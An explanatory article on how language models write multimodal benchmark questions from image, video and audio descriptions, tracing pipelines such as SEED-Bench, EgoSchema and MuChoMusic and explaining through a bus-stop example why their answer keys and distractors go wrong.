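# Benchmark questions written by language models from image captions: how they are made, how they go wrong and how they are checked

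## What does it mean to write test questions from captions?

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of questions about pictures, video or sound. Developers use it to measure and compare multimodal models, which are AI systems that take in such material as well as text. A person can write the questions while looking at the picture, but for many benchmarks a language model (a program trained to produce text) writes them, often from a description of the picture. The description may be a caption, a short text about the image written by a person or another model. Developers often add extracted cues, which are data that software has drawn from the image, such as object names, positions, colours and the words on a sign.

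A photograph shows a bus stop on a wet day. A woman in a yellow raincoat and rubber boots sits on a bench, holding a folded umbrella. A dog lies under the bench, a man stands half hidden behind the timetable, and there is a tree across the road. The caption reads, "A woman in a yellow raincoat sits at a bus stop with a folded umbrella while a dog lies under the bench." A language model given only this caption can write the question "What is the woman holding?" and offer four options: a folded umbrella, an open umbrella, a walking stick and a rolled newspaper.

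An item consists of the image, the question, the options and the answer key, which is the option that the benchmark counts as correct (here the folded umbrella). The other three options are distractors, which are meant to be wrong. "An open umbrella" is a near-miss distractor because it differs from the key in a single detail. The language model that wrote the question, options and key is the question writer. A multimodal model under test receives the image, the question and the options, and its score is the share of items on which its choice matches the key. Nobody checks the key against the photograph during scoring, so if the key is wrong, a model that read the picture correctly is marked wrong. As Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the final accuracy figure does not reveal the error.

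Test questions come with multiple-choice options mainly because free-form answers are hard to mark. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions from VQAv2, a widely used set about photographs, in its own words. The set's official word-matching program gave it 32%, but its score rose to 88% after people corrected the marking. Language models are better markers, but two versions of GPT-4o gave scores about 6% apart when marking the same answers to another test. A choice among four lettered options avoids these problems, but somebody has to write three tempting wrong answers, which has traditionally taken a good deal of human expertise.

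### Before ChatGPT

Researchers derived questions from captions before they used language models to do it. In 2015 the one public set of questions about images had about 7,000 questions on some 1,500 images. To make a larger one, Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, used rules to convert captions that people had written for the COCO photo collection. Their program parsed a caption, chose a word as the answer, replaced it with "what" and moved "what" to the front. "A man is riding a horse" became "What is the man riding?", with "horse" as the answer. Similar rules produced questions about number, colour and location. The resulting set, COCO-QA, had 117,684 questions with one-word answers, and about 70% of the questions were about objects. Some made no sense, such as "How many leftover donuts is the red bicycle holding?" (answer: three).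 The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) considered the conversion program's flaws the set's biggest shortcoming.

COCO-QA also provided early evidence that a good part of what looked like visual skill could come from the wording of the questions. Ren and colleagues trained a simple model on the questions without the images, and it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 7.3%, and their best system, which did use the images, scored 57.8%.

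*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues, 2022) replaced the rules for forming questions with trained models, in a method called VQ2A. A parser first extracted possible answers from the caption, such as "two", "bears" and "on the ice" from "two bears are laying down on the ice", and the method added "yes" and "no". A text model then wrote a question to fit each answer, such as "How many bears are laying on the ice?" for "two". A second model answered each question from the caption, and the method discarded the question and its intended answer if the two answers had too few words in common. This round-trip check removed "Are the bears sleeping?" with the intended answer "no", because the second model answered "yes".

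The check compares a question only with the caption, not the photograph, so it can be no more reliable than the caption. Changpinyo and colleagues examined 800 examples from each of two sources. The image supported the answer in 87.3% of the examples made from COCO's careful captions, but in only 66.0% of those made from text that accompanied pictures on the web. They mainly wanted training data, and for that purpose the noise did surprisingly little harm. On a standard human-written test, a model trained on the web examples scored 56.5%, against 60.0% for one trained on the COCO examples. The same noise does more harm in a benchmark, because a wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong, whereas a bad training example is only one among millions.

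### Why a language model, and why from text

The most obvious reason to generate questions automatically is cost. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an automatic pipeline that updates MMBench, an established multiple-choice test, with new images and questions. Each update produces about 5,900 items, takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Based on earlier studies, they estimate that producing a set of that size manually would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. The low cost also makes it practical to replace questions often. Models train on text and images from the web, so they may already have been trained on the items in an older benchmark. New questions about recent images reduce that risk.

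Developers have taken to the practice widely. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024, a few years into the boom, and found that 31.2% drew at least some of their material from language models. (43.3% included new items that the authors had written by hand; many benchmarks did both.)

Working from text also gives developers control over the questions. A developer who needs five hundred items on counting and five hundred on reading signs can ask for exactly those and supply the information each kind requires. Another reason to work from text in 2023 was that the language models available to write questions could not take images as input. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used other programs to turn each picture into text before ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote items about it.

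Many of the models that now write questions receive the image itself, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two that Liu and colleagues used, but text descriptions are still part of the process. For *SIQA* (2026), a test on the quality of scientific images, a multimodal model first describes the image, then writes questions from both the description and the image. MMBench-Live uses text to check answers. Software tools detect objects, estimate depth and read any words in the picture, and a language model with no access to the image uses their output to decide whether the proposed answer is correct. An error in a description can therefore still harm the benchmark, even when the model writing the questions was given the image.

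Models that can see the image still write faulty questions. *VISTAQA* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro miscounted cushions, the pips on dice and pieces of food when writing questions, and that they wrote some questions that were ambiguous and some that contained their own answer. Newer models may well count better, but better vision alone would not fix a question that gives away its answer, because the fault is in the wording.

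The number of faults that remain depends heavily on the task and on what the checkers look for. For MMBench-Live, Liu and colleagues had people check samples of the finished items and found 96.06% of the answers correct. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 230 answer keys are wrong. For *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about everyday photographs, human reviewers passed 758 of 1,172 machine-made candidates unchanged (64.7%), corrected the answer key of 245 and rejected 169. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the MMBench-Live sample had already been through automatic checks and its 96% covers only the answers. The MindEdit-Bench reviewers saw raw candidates, judged the wording too, and dealt with directions and distances that software had estimated from a photograph.

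### What makes an item sound

A little notation helps to keep the possible faults apart. Write an item as an image *v*, a question *q*, a key *a* and a set of distractors *D*. The test-taker sees *v*, *q* and the options, which are *a* and the members of *D* in some order. With the usual four options, *D* has three members. The item is sound if it meets four conditions:

1. *a* is true of *v*, as an answer to *q*.
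2. No member of *D* is also a correct answer to *q*.
3. A test-taker needs *v* to find *a*.
4. The item tests the skill under which the benchmark files it.

Let *t* be the text that the question writer receives in place of *v*. The writer can make sure that *a* agrees with *t*, but whether *a* also agrees with *v* depends on whether *t* is accurate and, for many questions, complete.

An accurate caption can still lead to a wrong key, as the bus stop example shows. Suppose the question is "How many people are at the bus stop?" and the key is "one", because the caption mentions only the woman. The man behind the timetable makes two. If "two" is among the distractors, the item penalises models that notice him. Such an item looks difficult to anyone who sees only the scores. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 existing benchmarks and ran 12 models on them. No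 model gave the expected answer on 695 items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of these were defective: the key was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring could not recognise a right answer.

When a caption is incomplete, a distractor can be correct as well as the key. Suppose the question is "What is the woman wearing?", the key is "a yellow raincoat" and one distractor is "rubber boots", but in the image she is wearing both. The question writer chose boots because they suit the weather, and nothing in the caption ruled them out. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit of questions that involve several images, removed ambiguous items, which included those with two or more defensible answers, like this one, and those where no answer follows from what the test-taker receives. The wording of a question can also make it ambiguous. In *MindEdit-Bench*, the most common reason for rejection was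 that a question referred to one object in a view that held several similar ones. For example, "Where is the dog?" would be ambiguous if there were a second dog at the bus stop.

A checker can easily look for a second correct option without verifying the marked answer. When Zhang and colleagues convert an open question into a multiple-choice one, they require exactly one correct answer, but they keep the original question and answer and check the distractors instead. That is reasonable if the source is reliable. If the original answer is wrong, the item is faulty even if all three distractors are clearly wrong.

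An item can have a true key and false distractors and still not test whether a model can use the image. No one needs a photograph to answer "What has the woman brought to keep off the rain?" when the options are an umbrella, a toaster, a violin and a ladder. *ASTERISM* removed a real item in which the names of two castle towers pointed to stone as the answer. Tests with distractors written by people can have the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues gave five models only the text of the questions, the average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, both of which have human-written distractors. Replacing the toaster with a wide-brimmed hat would make the photograph matter again. But a woman at a wet bus stop is much more likely to have a hat than a toaster, so the new distractor is also more likely to be true.

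The remaining condition is that the question must test the ability it is labelled with. Suppose a benchmark lists "Which is farther from the camera, the bench or the tree?" under depth perception. The key, "the tree", is true, the only distractor is false, and nobody could be sure of the answer without the image. But the tree is also higher in the picture, so a model can get the mark by choosing whichever object is higher. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that many models take this shortcut and fail systematically when the higher object is not the farther one. Bean and colleagues discuss the general problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about an ability, and advise developers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For depth, that means including scenes in which the nearer object is higher in the picture, such as a shop sign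 close to the camera that appears above a distant car.

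## How does a pipeline turn an image into a multiple-choice question?

SEED-Bench, which Li and colleagues built in July 2023, is the clearest early example of the method. The bus stop photograph is enough to illustrate the steps, with made-up output in place of real output from the programs that described each picture.

### From photograph to text

Li and colleagues took their photographs from CC3M, a collection of web images with accompanying text. That text was too noisy to use, so they generated new captions with a captioning model called Tag2Text. They then dropped every image whose caption contained five nouns or fewer, because a sparse scene gives a question writer little to ask about. The bus stop caption has six nouns (woman, raincoat, bus stop, umbrella, dog and bench), the minimum needed to keep an image.

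Several programs then described each remaining image. BLIP-2 captioned the scene as a whole, while Tag2Text built its caption up from the individual objects. SAM, a segmentation model, traced the outline of each object, which gave a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the object. Tag2Text named the objects, an attribute detector added properties such as colour, and GRiT wrote a short phrase about each one (a "dense caption"). PaddleOCR read any words in the picture. For the bus stop, the combined record might look like this:

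| Program | Invented output for the bus stop |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | "a woman sitting at a bus stop with a dog" |
| Tag2Text (caption) | "A woman in a yellow raincoat sits at a bus stop with a folded umbrella while a dog lies under the bench" |
| SAM and Tag2Text (boxes and labels) | woman (0.35, 0.30, 0.55, 0.85); bench (0.28, 0.58, 0.66, 0.86); dog (0.40, 0.74, 0.60, 0.90); umbrella (0.48, 0.50, 0.53, 0.80); tree (0.72, 0.08, 0.90, 0.52) |
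| Attribute detector | raincoat: yellow; dog: brown; umbrella: black; umbrella: dark, closed |
| GRiT | "a brown dog lying on the ground"; "a woman wearing a yellow coat" |
| PaddleOCR | "14"; "HARBOUR ROAD" |

The four numbers for each box give the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges, as fractions of the picture's width and height measured from the top left corner.

This is much more information than a caption gives, but it omits the man behind the timetable and the woman's rubber boots because no program detected them. The attribute detector has also listed one umbrella twice. The boxes are two-dimensional, so they don't show depth. The dog's box overlaps the bench's box, but it would also do so if the dog were lying in front of the bench, and only the Tag2Text caption makes the dog's position clear.

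### Instructions for the question writer

Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the record, a general instruction and one of nine specific instructions, each for a different skill. Questions about an object's location or the relation between two objects had to be based on the coordinates. Counting questions had to begin with "How many" and offer only numbers as answers, and questions about the scene as a whole had to be answerable at a glance. For visual reasoning questions, such as why something is happening, they used GPT-4 instead because it reasoned better.

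The general instruction required ChatGPT to write as if it were looking at the picture, turning coordinates into ordinary language and never mentioning captions or boxes. It could ask "Where is the dog?" but not "Which object has its top edge at 0.74?" The items therefore read naturally, but readers can't tell from the wording whether a fact came from matching outputs from three programs or from one program's guess.

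ChatGPT also had to keep visual details out of the question, so that the test-taker would have to find them. For example, "Why has the woman at the rainy bus stop brought an umbrella?" gives away the answer. Removing "at the rainy bus stop" would at least leave the weather for the test-taker to find.

Each question needed four plausible options. Li and colleagues say they aimed to make all three distractors similar to the correct answer, but the instruction requires only one to be "incorrect but very similar to the correct one".

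They warned ChatGPT that the record could be inaccurate, that objects could be missing from it and that the attribute detector could list the same object several times. It was therefore to write a question only when it was confident of the answer. This was a sensible precaution with a limited reach. Without the photograph, ChatGPT could judge only whether the pieces of text agreed with one another. Two umbrellas in the attribute list and a single umbrella in the caption are a visible conflict, and a cautious writer would avoid asking how many there are. No such conflict points to the missing man. ChatGPT could follow the instruction faithfully and still produce the second of these items:

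- **Spatial relation.** Where is the dog in relation to the bench? (A) On it. (B) Under it. (C) Beside it. (D) Behind it. Proposed key: B.
- **Counting.** How many people are at the bus stop? (A) One. (B) Two. (C) Three. (D) Four. Proposed key: A.

### The filter and the annotators

Some of the questions ChatGPT wrote could be answered without the image. To remove them, Li and colleagues gave the questions without their images to three language models, Vicuna-7B, Flan-T5-XXL and LLaMA-7B, and deleted those that all three answered correctly. This removed 5.52% of the questions. A question stayed in if even one model got it wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining questions could be guessed without the image.

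Human annotators then looked at each image, chose the correct option and assigned the item to a skill. They discarded items that could not be answered from the image and items with no correct option or more than one.

The dog item passes easily. On the counting item, an annotator who notices the man will choose "two". SEED-Bench takes its answer keys from the annotators, so the item stays in the benchmark with a better key than the one ChatGPT proposed. An annotator who overlooks the man will choose "one", and the error goes into the benchmark. If ChatGPT had offered one, three, four and five, a careful annotator would have found no correct option and rejected the item.

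SEED-Bench has 19,242 items, including those about videos. They are spread unevenly across skills, with 4,649 on where an object is and only 85 on reading text. Annotators could correct an answer key or reject an item, but they did not add questions about things the programs had missed, such as the woman's boots. The range of the image questions therefore depends on what software could detect in 2023.

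### Human labels as the source of the key

For videos, Li and colleagues used collections in which people had already labelled what happens, because they considered it extremely difficult to extract reliable information about actions with the models then available. The human label became the correct answer, and ChatGPT wrote only the three distractors.

The video questions came from 1,740 clips in Something-Something V2, which show people doing simple things with everyday objects, and 138 long kitchen recordings in EPIC-KITCHENS. A third collection, Breakfast, supplied questions about the order in which people carry out the steps of a task. One question asks whether someone throws an object in the air and catches it or lets it fall, a difference that a caption of a single frame would miss.

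This arrangement makes a wrong answer key less likely, but the questions can only cover what the labels describe. If people had labelled a film of the bus stop "waiting for a bus", a language model could write distractors such as "getting off a bus", but it couldn't write a question about the dog.

Four months later, *SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) kept the automatic pipeline for images, with the same kinds of extracted cues, the language-model filter and the annotators, but used it as one of three ways to produce items. It has 24,371 items covering 27 skills, including understanding charts and memes and image generation. For skills that already had labelled datasets, ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote a question from the label, and the distractors came either from the labels of other examples or from ChatGPT. Where no suitable data existed, people designed the questions and ChatGPT helped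 with the distractors. Asking ChatGPT for distractors similar to the key risks producing some that are too close to it, and annotators removed these.

### Question writers that see the image

Developers have found new uses for text when the question writer can also see the image. *MoGround* (2026), which studies whether models rely more on pictures or on text, gives the question writer both the image and its caption. For one kind of item, the writer must ask about something that appears only in the image. Before finishing, it has to reread the caption and choose another question if the caption even loosely hints at the answer. The distractors must be plausible to someone who has read only the caption but wrong to someone who has seen the image. The man behind the timetable, whose omission from the caption spoiled an item in the SEED-Bench procedure, would suit this kind of item. The question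 could ask how many people are waiting, with "two" as the answer and "one" as a distractor.

A study can also vary what the question writer receives. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used one template to produce four variants of its questions, changing only the context given to the writer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one variant from the image alone and others from the image and text. Most benchmarks change the source and the instructions together, but a fixed template makes it possible to separate their effects.

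In MMBench-Live, Liu and colleagues have several multimodal models draft items about each image, then choose the best draft using rules and a model's comparison of the drafts. Each draft consists of a question, an answer and a plan, which lists operations that software can carry out on the image. For example, a plan for counting the people at a bus stop might be to detect every person and count the bounding boxes. The pipeline accepts the item only if a language model that can't see the image reaches the proposed answer from the results of these operations.

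If the question writer counts the half-hidden man and proposes "two", but the person detector finds only the woman, the pipeline would reject a correct item. It would accept the wrong answer, "one", if the writer had also missed the man, because the writer and the detector would then agree.

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) still includes a prompt for writing four-option questions from an image description alone. The prompt closely resembles the one used for SEED-Bench. Both call for questions about a fine detail or a spatial relation, with options that all sound plausible. The resulting questions, however, are meant for training rather than testing.

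### Narrations, commentary and object tracks

Video gives developers a wider choice of source text. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) used recordings from Ego4D, a large collection filmed with cameras that people wore during daily life. Human narrators had repeatedly paused these recordings to describe everything the wearer did. The developers cut out three-minute clips that each had at least 30 sentences of narration, then gave those sentences to a language model. Unlike the bus stop record, this text came from people who had watched the footage.

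Mangalam and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the writing. Asking for three complete items at once was cheap, but the questions resembled one another, the keys were often wrong and the distractors were often correct. Asking for one item at a time improved the answers but still produced near-identical questions. In the method they chose, one call wrote three different questions and a second wrote the key and four distractors for each. This cost 30% less than using separate calls for the keys and the distractors, and the keys were better, perhaps because the model could compare the right answer with the wrong ones while writing it. They tested about 85 versions of the prompts on ten clips each. GPT-4, Bard and Claude wrote usable items often enough, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not.

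Programs then removed items containing words such as "narrations" or "timestamp" that had leaked from the prompt, and a language model that received no narrations was used to remove items it could guess. The first round of human checks still kept only about one item in four or five. Annotators rejected items with a wrong key or a distractor that was also correct, and questions that a viewer could answer from less than 30 seconds of the clip. More than 97% of the remaining items passed a second round, leaving just over 5,000. Many rejected items may have been correct but needed too little of the video, so the high rejection rate does not show that most of the keys were wrong. Still, it shows that accurate, detailed human descriptions are not enough to make a language model's questions fit for use.

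*MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about why a film-maker or game designer made a particular choice, which ordinary captions rarely cover. The pipeline therefore began with more than 10,000 video essays, in which critics talk over extracts from the works they discuss. A multimodal model captioned every ten seconds of video with the help of the critic's words, and the question writer received the captions and the full transcript. It wrote the correct answer before the wrong options so that the correct answer would not stand out in style. A separate step then added wrong options using seven kinds of error. Models under test see the clip with the critic's voice removed.

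Here the text contains information that the clip lacks, the opposite of the problem in the bus stop example. A question may depend on a remark by the critic that nothing on screen supports, so expert reviewers had to look for such questions. Fan and colleagues audited an early draft of 5,000 questions and found severe errors in around 9%, including answer keys that pointed to nonexistent options. They revised the prompts after each round of review, and the finished set has 4,016 questions.

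### Fixing the key before the language model writes

Another approach takes the choice of answer away from the language model altogether. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *TOC-Bench*, test whether a model can keep track of an object through a video, including when it disappears from view. Suppose that a van passes in front of the bus stop, hides the dog for three seconds and drives on. The pipeline handles the scene as follows:

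1. A multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at up to ten frames and lists the people and objects, such as "brown dog".
2. The tracking program SAM3 follows each of them through the video and records its outline in every frame where it is visible.
3. Rules turn these tracks into a timeline of events. The dog's outline shrinks to nothing while the van's box overlaps its position, which counts as a full occlusion, and then the dog reappears.
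4. A template produces a question from the timeline with the options and the key already in place: did the dog leave the frame, or did something fully block it?
5. GPT-5.4-mini improves the wording. It may not alter the key, the numbers or set phrases such as "fully blocked", and a program restores the original text of any field in which it does.

The rules produced 547,610 possible questions from 6,000 videos, and the templates and limits on each video reduced these to 45,527 items. Some items are about things that never appear in the video. For example, if there is no red scooter, the correct answer to "When does the red scooter arrive?" is "There is no red scooter in the video." Automatic filters then removed items that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from frames in the wrong order, which left 17,900.

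Chen and colleagues had people check 3,000 of these. The annotators repaired clumsy wording and removed items only for serious problems such as tracking errors, wrong answers or insufficient visual evidence, but they still removed 677, or about 23%. No language model had chosen any of the answer keys, so keeping that choice away from the model doesn't guarantee a correct key. This design prevents a language model from inventing facts that are not in the record, but it doesn't correct errors in the record itself. If SAM3 loses the dog behind the van and treats it as a new animal when it comes back, the rules will derive a wrong answer.

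*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) combines templates with heavier human editing. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts objects and their attributes, positions and uses from each indoor video in several passes. The developers merge the passes, check the result against the footage and use it to fill in question templates. Annotators then revise every question and add their own.

### Music

The same problem is harder with music recordings, because a short description captures so little of a piece. *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) started from two sets of captions written by people. In one, professional musicians described ten-second extracts, and in the other, music enthusiasts wrote single sentences about two-minute extracts. Gemini 1.0 Pro received the captions for a track, some short labels and three worked examples. It first summarised the information, then wrote questions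 with four options and explained its choice of each distractor.

In each question, one distractor was relevant to the question but false of the music, another was true of the music but did not answer the question, and the third was neither true nor relevant. For "Which instrument initiates the piece?", the correct answer was "acoustic guitar", and the distractors included "synthesizer" and "rueful tune", the second of which may well describe the recording but is not an instrument.

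Weck and colleagues asked 222 people to listen to the extracts and mark every option that answered the question. Between three and five people judged each item. The researchers dropped an item if fewer than half chose the intended answer or if more than half marked the same distractor. They kept 1,187 of 2,091 items (57%). As with EgoSchema, people had written the source text, but a large share of the items still had to be dropped.

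Listeners had confirmed the answer keys, but the questions might still be answerable without hearing the music. *Are you really listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on MuChoMusic without any sound. Eight scored above 50% and the best reached 56.4%, while guessing would score 25%. On one question, Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the rueful tune because it was not an instrument, then chose the guitar because guitars often open songs. The rueful tune was the true but irrelevant distractor, which was meant to show how a model went wrong but made the answer easier to find.

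Zang and colleagues kept the questions and keys and replaced the distractors. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a large number of candidates from the description, the question and the key, and a small text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, measured how tempting they were. For a question *q* with key *a* and distractors *D*, their "perceptual index" is

PI = *p*(*D* | *q*) / [*p*(*a* | *q*) + *p*(*D* | *q*)],

where *p* is the probability that the text-only model assigns to choosing the key or any of the distractors. PI is therefore the share of the model's choice that falls on wrong answers. If all four options are equally tempting, it is 0.75. The average for MuChoMusic was 0.427, so the model put about 57% of its probability on the right answer without hearing a note. With the new distractors the average rose to 0.861, and text-only models fell to about the level of chance.

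This fixes the weakness that the index measures. The index does not test whether a distractor is false of the recording, and a model without audio may rate a phrase as likely because it is true. *UniVerse* (2026) uses the same index to filter questions about music from less studied cultures, and also has experts check the answers using written notation and captions. *Music I Care About* (2026), which presents an automated method for building tests from music a user chooses, found that models still scored above chance when the music was withheld or replaced with noise. The paper names Zang and colleagues' method as a possible remedy.

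Some researchers have concluded that people should write the questions. In *HumMusQA*, Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026) argue that questions generated from short captions and tags are shallow and miss details such as which intervals make a background guitar dissonant. Three music theory experts wrote 320 questions on 108 tracks. They answered one another's questions without seeing the correct answers, then revised the questions until no disagreement remained.

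The questions became more demanding, but many could still be guessed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.7% from the text alone and 55.9% with the audio. On the questions that required the most musical knowledge, the recording made almost no difference (50.0% without it and 50.5% with it). Human experts can supply musical knowledge that a caption lacks, but they can also give an answer away. In one of their questions, the phrase "very popular type of synthesizer sound" was enough to point to a "supersaw", because the other options were basic waveforms. *MUB* (2026) instead derives its answers from labels that people had already attached to whole recordings, much as SEED-Bench did with videos.

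### Speech and long recordings

*KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes Korean speech tests whose questions are made in three ways, depending on what each source contains. A language model writes questions about facts and topics from the transcript, and people review them. The transcript doesn't capture the voice, so questions about a speaker's age or the number of speakers are generated by rule from data already stored with the recording. Where neither source is enough, as with a speaker's role or general counting, a person listens and writes the question, and a second person answers it from the audio alone.

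*MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test on long recordings in several languages, uses separate model calls to write the question and the answer. The first call writes a question from a plan that lists the evidence, without a prepared answer. The second call, given only the question and the evidence, works out the answer. This helps prevent questions that make sense only to someone who already knows the intended answer, although both calls depend on the same evidence. Human reviewers listen to the relevant passages and correct the items.

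Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) made the most elaborate text record for *LongAudioSpan*, a set of questions about recordings lasting from ten minutes to more than two hours. Software transcribes the speech, a language model divides the transcript into segments of up to about five minutes, and a multimodal model describes the voices, background and other sounds in each segment. A language model then identifies the speakers and links related passages. This produces a list of facts, each tied to a stretch of time, and the question writer must cite the facts that support its answer. A multimodal model checks every cited fact against the audio, and the question is discarded if any of them fails.

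This protects against false statements in the description but not against gaps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that anything missing from the description cannot become a question, and that gaps are hard to avoid with an hour-long recording. Because the questions are written from the description, their answers are easy to find in it. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 80.2% of the multiple-choice items about the original recordings from the description alone, while the best model given the audio scored 74.6%.

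For another 1,080 items, they avoided part of the problem by inserting a sound into the recording, silencing a passage, or changing its volume or speed. If a program adds a doorbell at three known points, the number of times it rings is certain without a caption. Other questions still rely on the written description, such as what people are discussing at one of those points and how it relates to the rest of the recording. Human reviewers listen to every item. For the altered recordings, they also confirm that the change is audible and that nobody could mistake it for an original sound.

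## Why can the answer key be wrong?

An answer key can be wrong because the language model writes it from a text description instead of the picture. The description may contain a false statement, or the software that listed the objects may have missed, duplicated or mislabelled one. The model can also misread coordinates, add a guess, or treat anything the description omits as absent from the picture.

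### False statements in captions

If a caption calls a woman's yellow raincoat orange, a language model that sees only the caption will make "orange" the correct answer to a question about the coat's colour. To find out how often models misdescribe images, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had ten models describe images for *HalDec-Bench* and had people check every sentence. They counted a sentence as incorrect if any part of it misdescribed the image. For *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did the same with five models and 500 videos lasting from four seconds to 90 minutes.

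| Captioning model | Material | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Images | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Images | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | Images | 8.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Images | 14.8% |
| ShareGPT's captioner (2023) | Images | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Videos | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Videos | 26.5% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | Videos | 44.9% |

The image figures pool all of a model's sentences, while the video figures are averages per caption. Small differences between the best image captioners mean little, because a recheck of 539 sentences found that about 3% of the human verdicts were wrong. The gap between images and videos is much larger. Depending on the model, 85.6% to 94.0% of video captions had at least one incorrect sentence, and many of the errors were about what happened, in what order or how often.

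The rate of wrong answer keys may differ from these rates, because an incorrect sentence usually contains some correct facts too, and there may be no question about the false one. But prompts often call for questions about fine details, which captions tend to get wrong. Saito and colleagues found the fewest errors in opening sentences, which usually give an overview, and the most in the second to fourth sentences.

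A language model without the picture also has little basis for detecting a false detail in the caption, because false details often fit the scene. Saito and colleagues paired caption sentences with random images, so that the picture could not help, and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. It assigned higher probabilities to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones.

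### Missed, duplicated and mislabelled objects

Suppose another photograph of the bus stop shows four people, one of them partly covering another. Many object detectors propose several boxes for each object, then delete any box that overlaps too much with one with a higher confidence score. They measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

In the notation used for the bus stop record, suppose the person in front has the box (0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and the person behind has the box (0.36, 0.22, 0.54, 0.90). The boxes share an area of 0.095 and together cover 0.167, so their overlap is 0.095 / 0.167, or 0.57. If the limit is 0.5, the detector treats the box of the person behind as a duplicate and deletes it, leaving three people in the record.

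The question writer asks "How many people are at the bus stop?", with "3" as the key and "2", "4" and "5" as distractors. The image shows four people, one of whom the detector missed, so a model is marked wrong for counting all four and right for missing the same person. This can easily happen with counting questions because the most tempting distractors are one away from the key, as is the correct count when the detector is off by one.

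Raising the limit to 0.6 would keep the fourth person, but in another photograph it might leave two boxes around one person and make the count too high. Even with a warning like the one in the SEED-Bench prompt, the language model writing the questions cannot identify which counts are unreliable.

The answer can also be wrong when the number comes from a caption. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated millions of yes/no questions from COCO's labels and captions and from GQA, a collection of images with lists of their objects, attributes and relations. For counting questions, they used a number from a caption only if it matched the labelled objects. For a set of training questions, they also had three multimodal models check the answers against the images. One author then inspected a sample that had passed both checks and still found a wrong fact or answer in 5 of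 40 counting cases, though the sample is small.

A label can also be wrong. In Qi and Wang's stored labels, a plate of chicken is labeled as a sandwich. "Yes" would therefore be the wrong answer to "Is there a sandwich in the image?", however carefully the question was written.

### Positions worked out from coordinates

Even accurate boxes can lead to a false statement about where things are. In the original bus stop record, the centre of the woman's box is 0.45 of the way across the picture and the bench's is 0.47. A writer that compares the centres could write that the woman is to the left of the bench, when she is sitting on it. Vertical positions are measured down from the top edge, so a writer that treats a larger number as "higher" will reverse above and below.

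The key can also be wrong because the right side of an image isn't always a person's right. The umbrella's centre, at 0.505, is to the right of the woman's. For a question about which hand is holding the umbrella, the key "her right hand" would be wrong if she is facing the camera. Li and colleagues acknowledge that spatial relations in SEED-Bench can be ambiguous.

Qi and Wang tried to avoid some of this ambiguity by specifying "in the image" in their spatial questions and asking only about left, right, above and below. The questions came in pairs with opposite stored answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether a car is below it. One of the authors answered them from the images without seeing the stored answers. In 153 of 372 pairs (41.1%), at least one question was impossible to answer from the image. In another 68, the author gave the same answer to both questions,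 which can happen if a picture contains two cars, one above the skateboard and one below it. In total, 221 pairs (59.4%) were unusable as written, a much higher share than for any other type of question in the study.

### Guesses added by the question writer

The caption of the bus stop photograph doesn't identify the dog's owner. A language model might still ask "Whose dog is under the bench?" and mark "the woman's" as correct, although the dog could belong to the man behind the timetable. It might also give "raining" as the answer to a question about the weather because the caption mentions a raincoat, although the folded umbrella could mean that the rain has stopped. Questions about causes and intentions tend to lead to such guesses because captions seldom mention either. Many of the guesses will be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot.

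Language models go beyond their sources when writing questions even when no image is involved. In *CARTE* (2026), a text-only test of knowledge about the regions of France, two people reviewed 1,092 machine-generated questions and judged 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain. One common problem was that questions about France as a whole were assigned to a single region. Some questions were about other countries.

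### What a caption leaves out

A caption never mentions everything in the picture. Nobody captioning the bus stop would list the kerb, the drain, the woman's earrings and every cloud. There may be a litter bin in the picture even if the caption doesn't mention one.

Question writers often need to know what is not in an image. The key "no" to "Is there a litter bin?" depends on such a fact, and so does a count of "one person", which implies that nobody else is there. A writer with only the caption can get these facts by treating whatever the caption omits as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. This works for a railway's own timetable because the railway lists every train it runs. A caption may leave out things that are in the image, so a key based on this assumption can be wrong.

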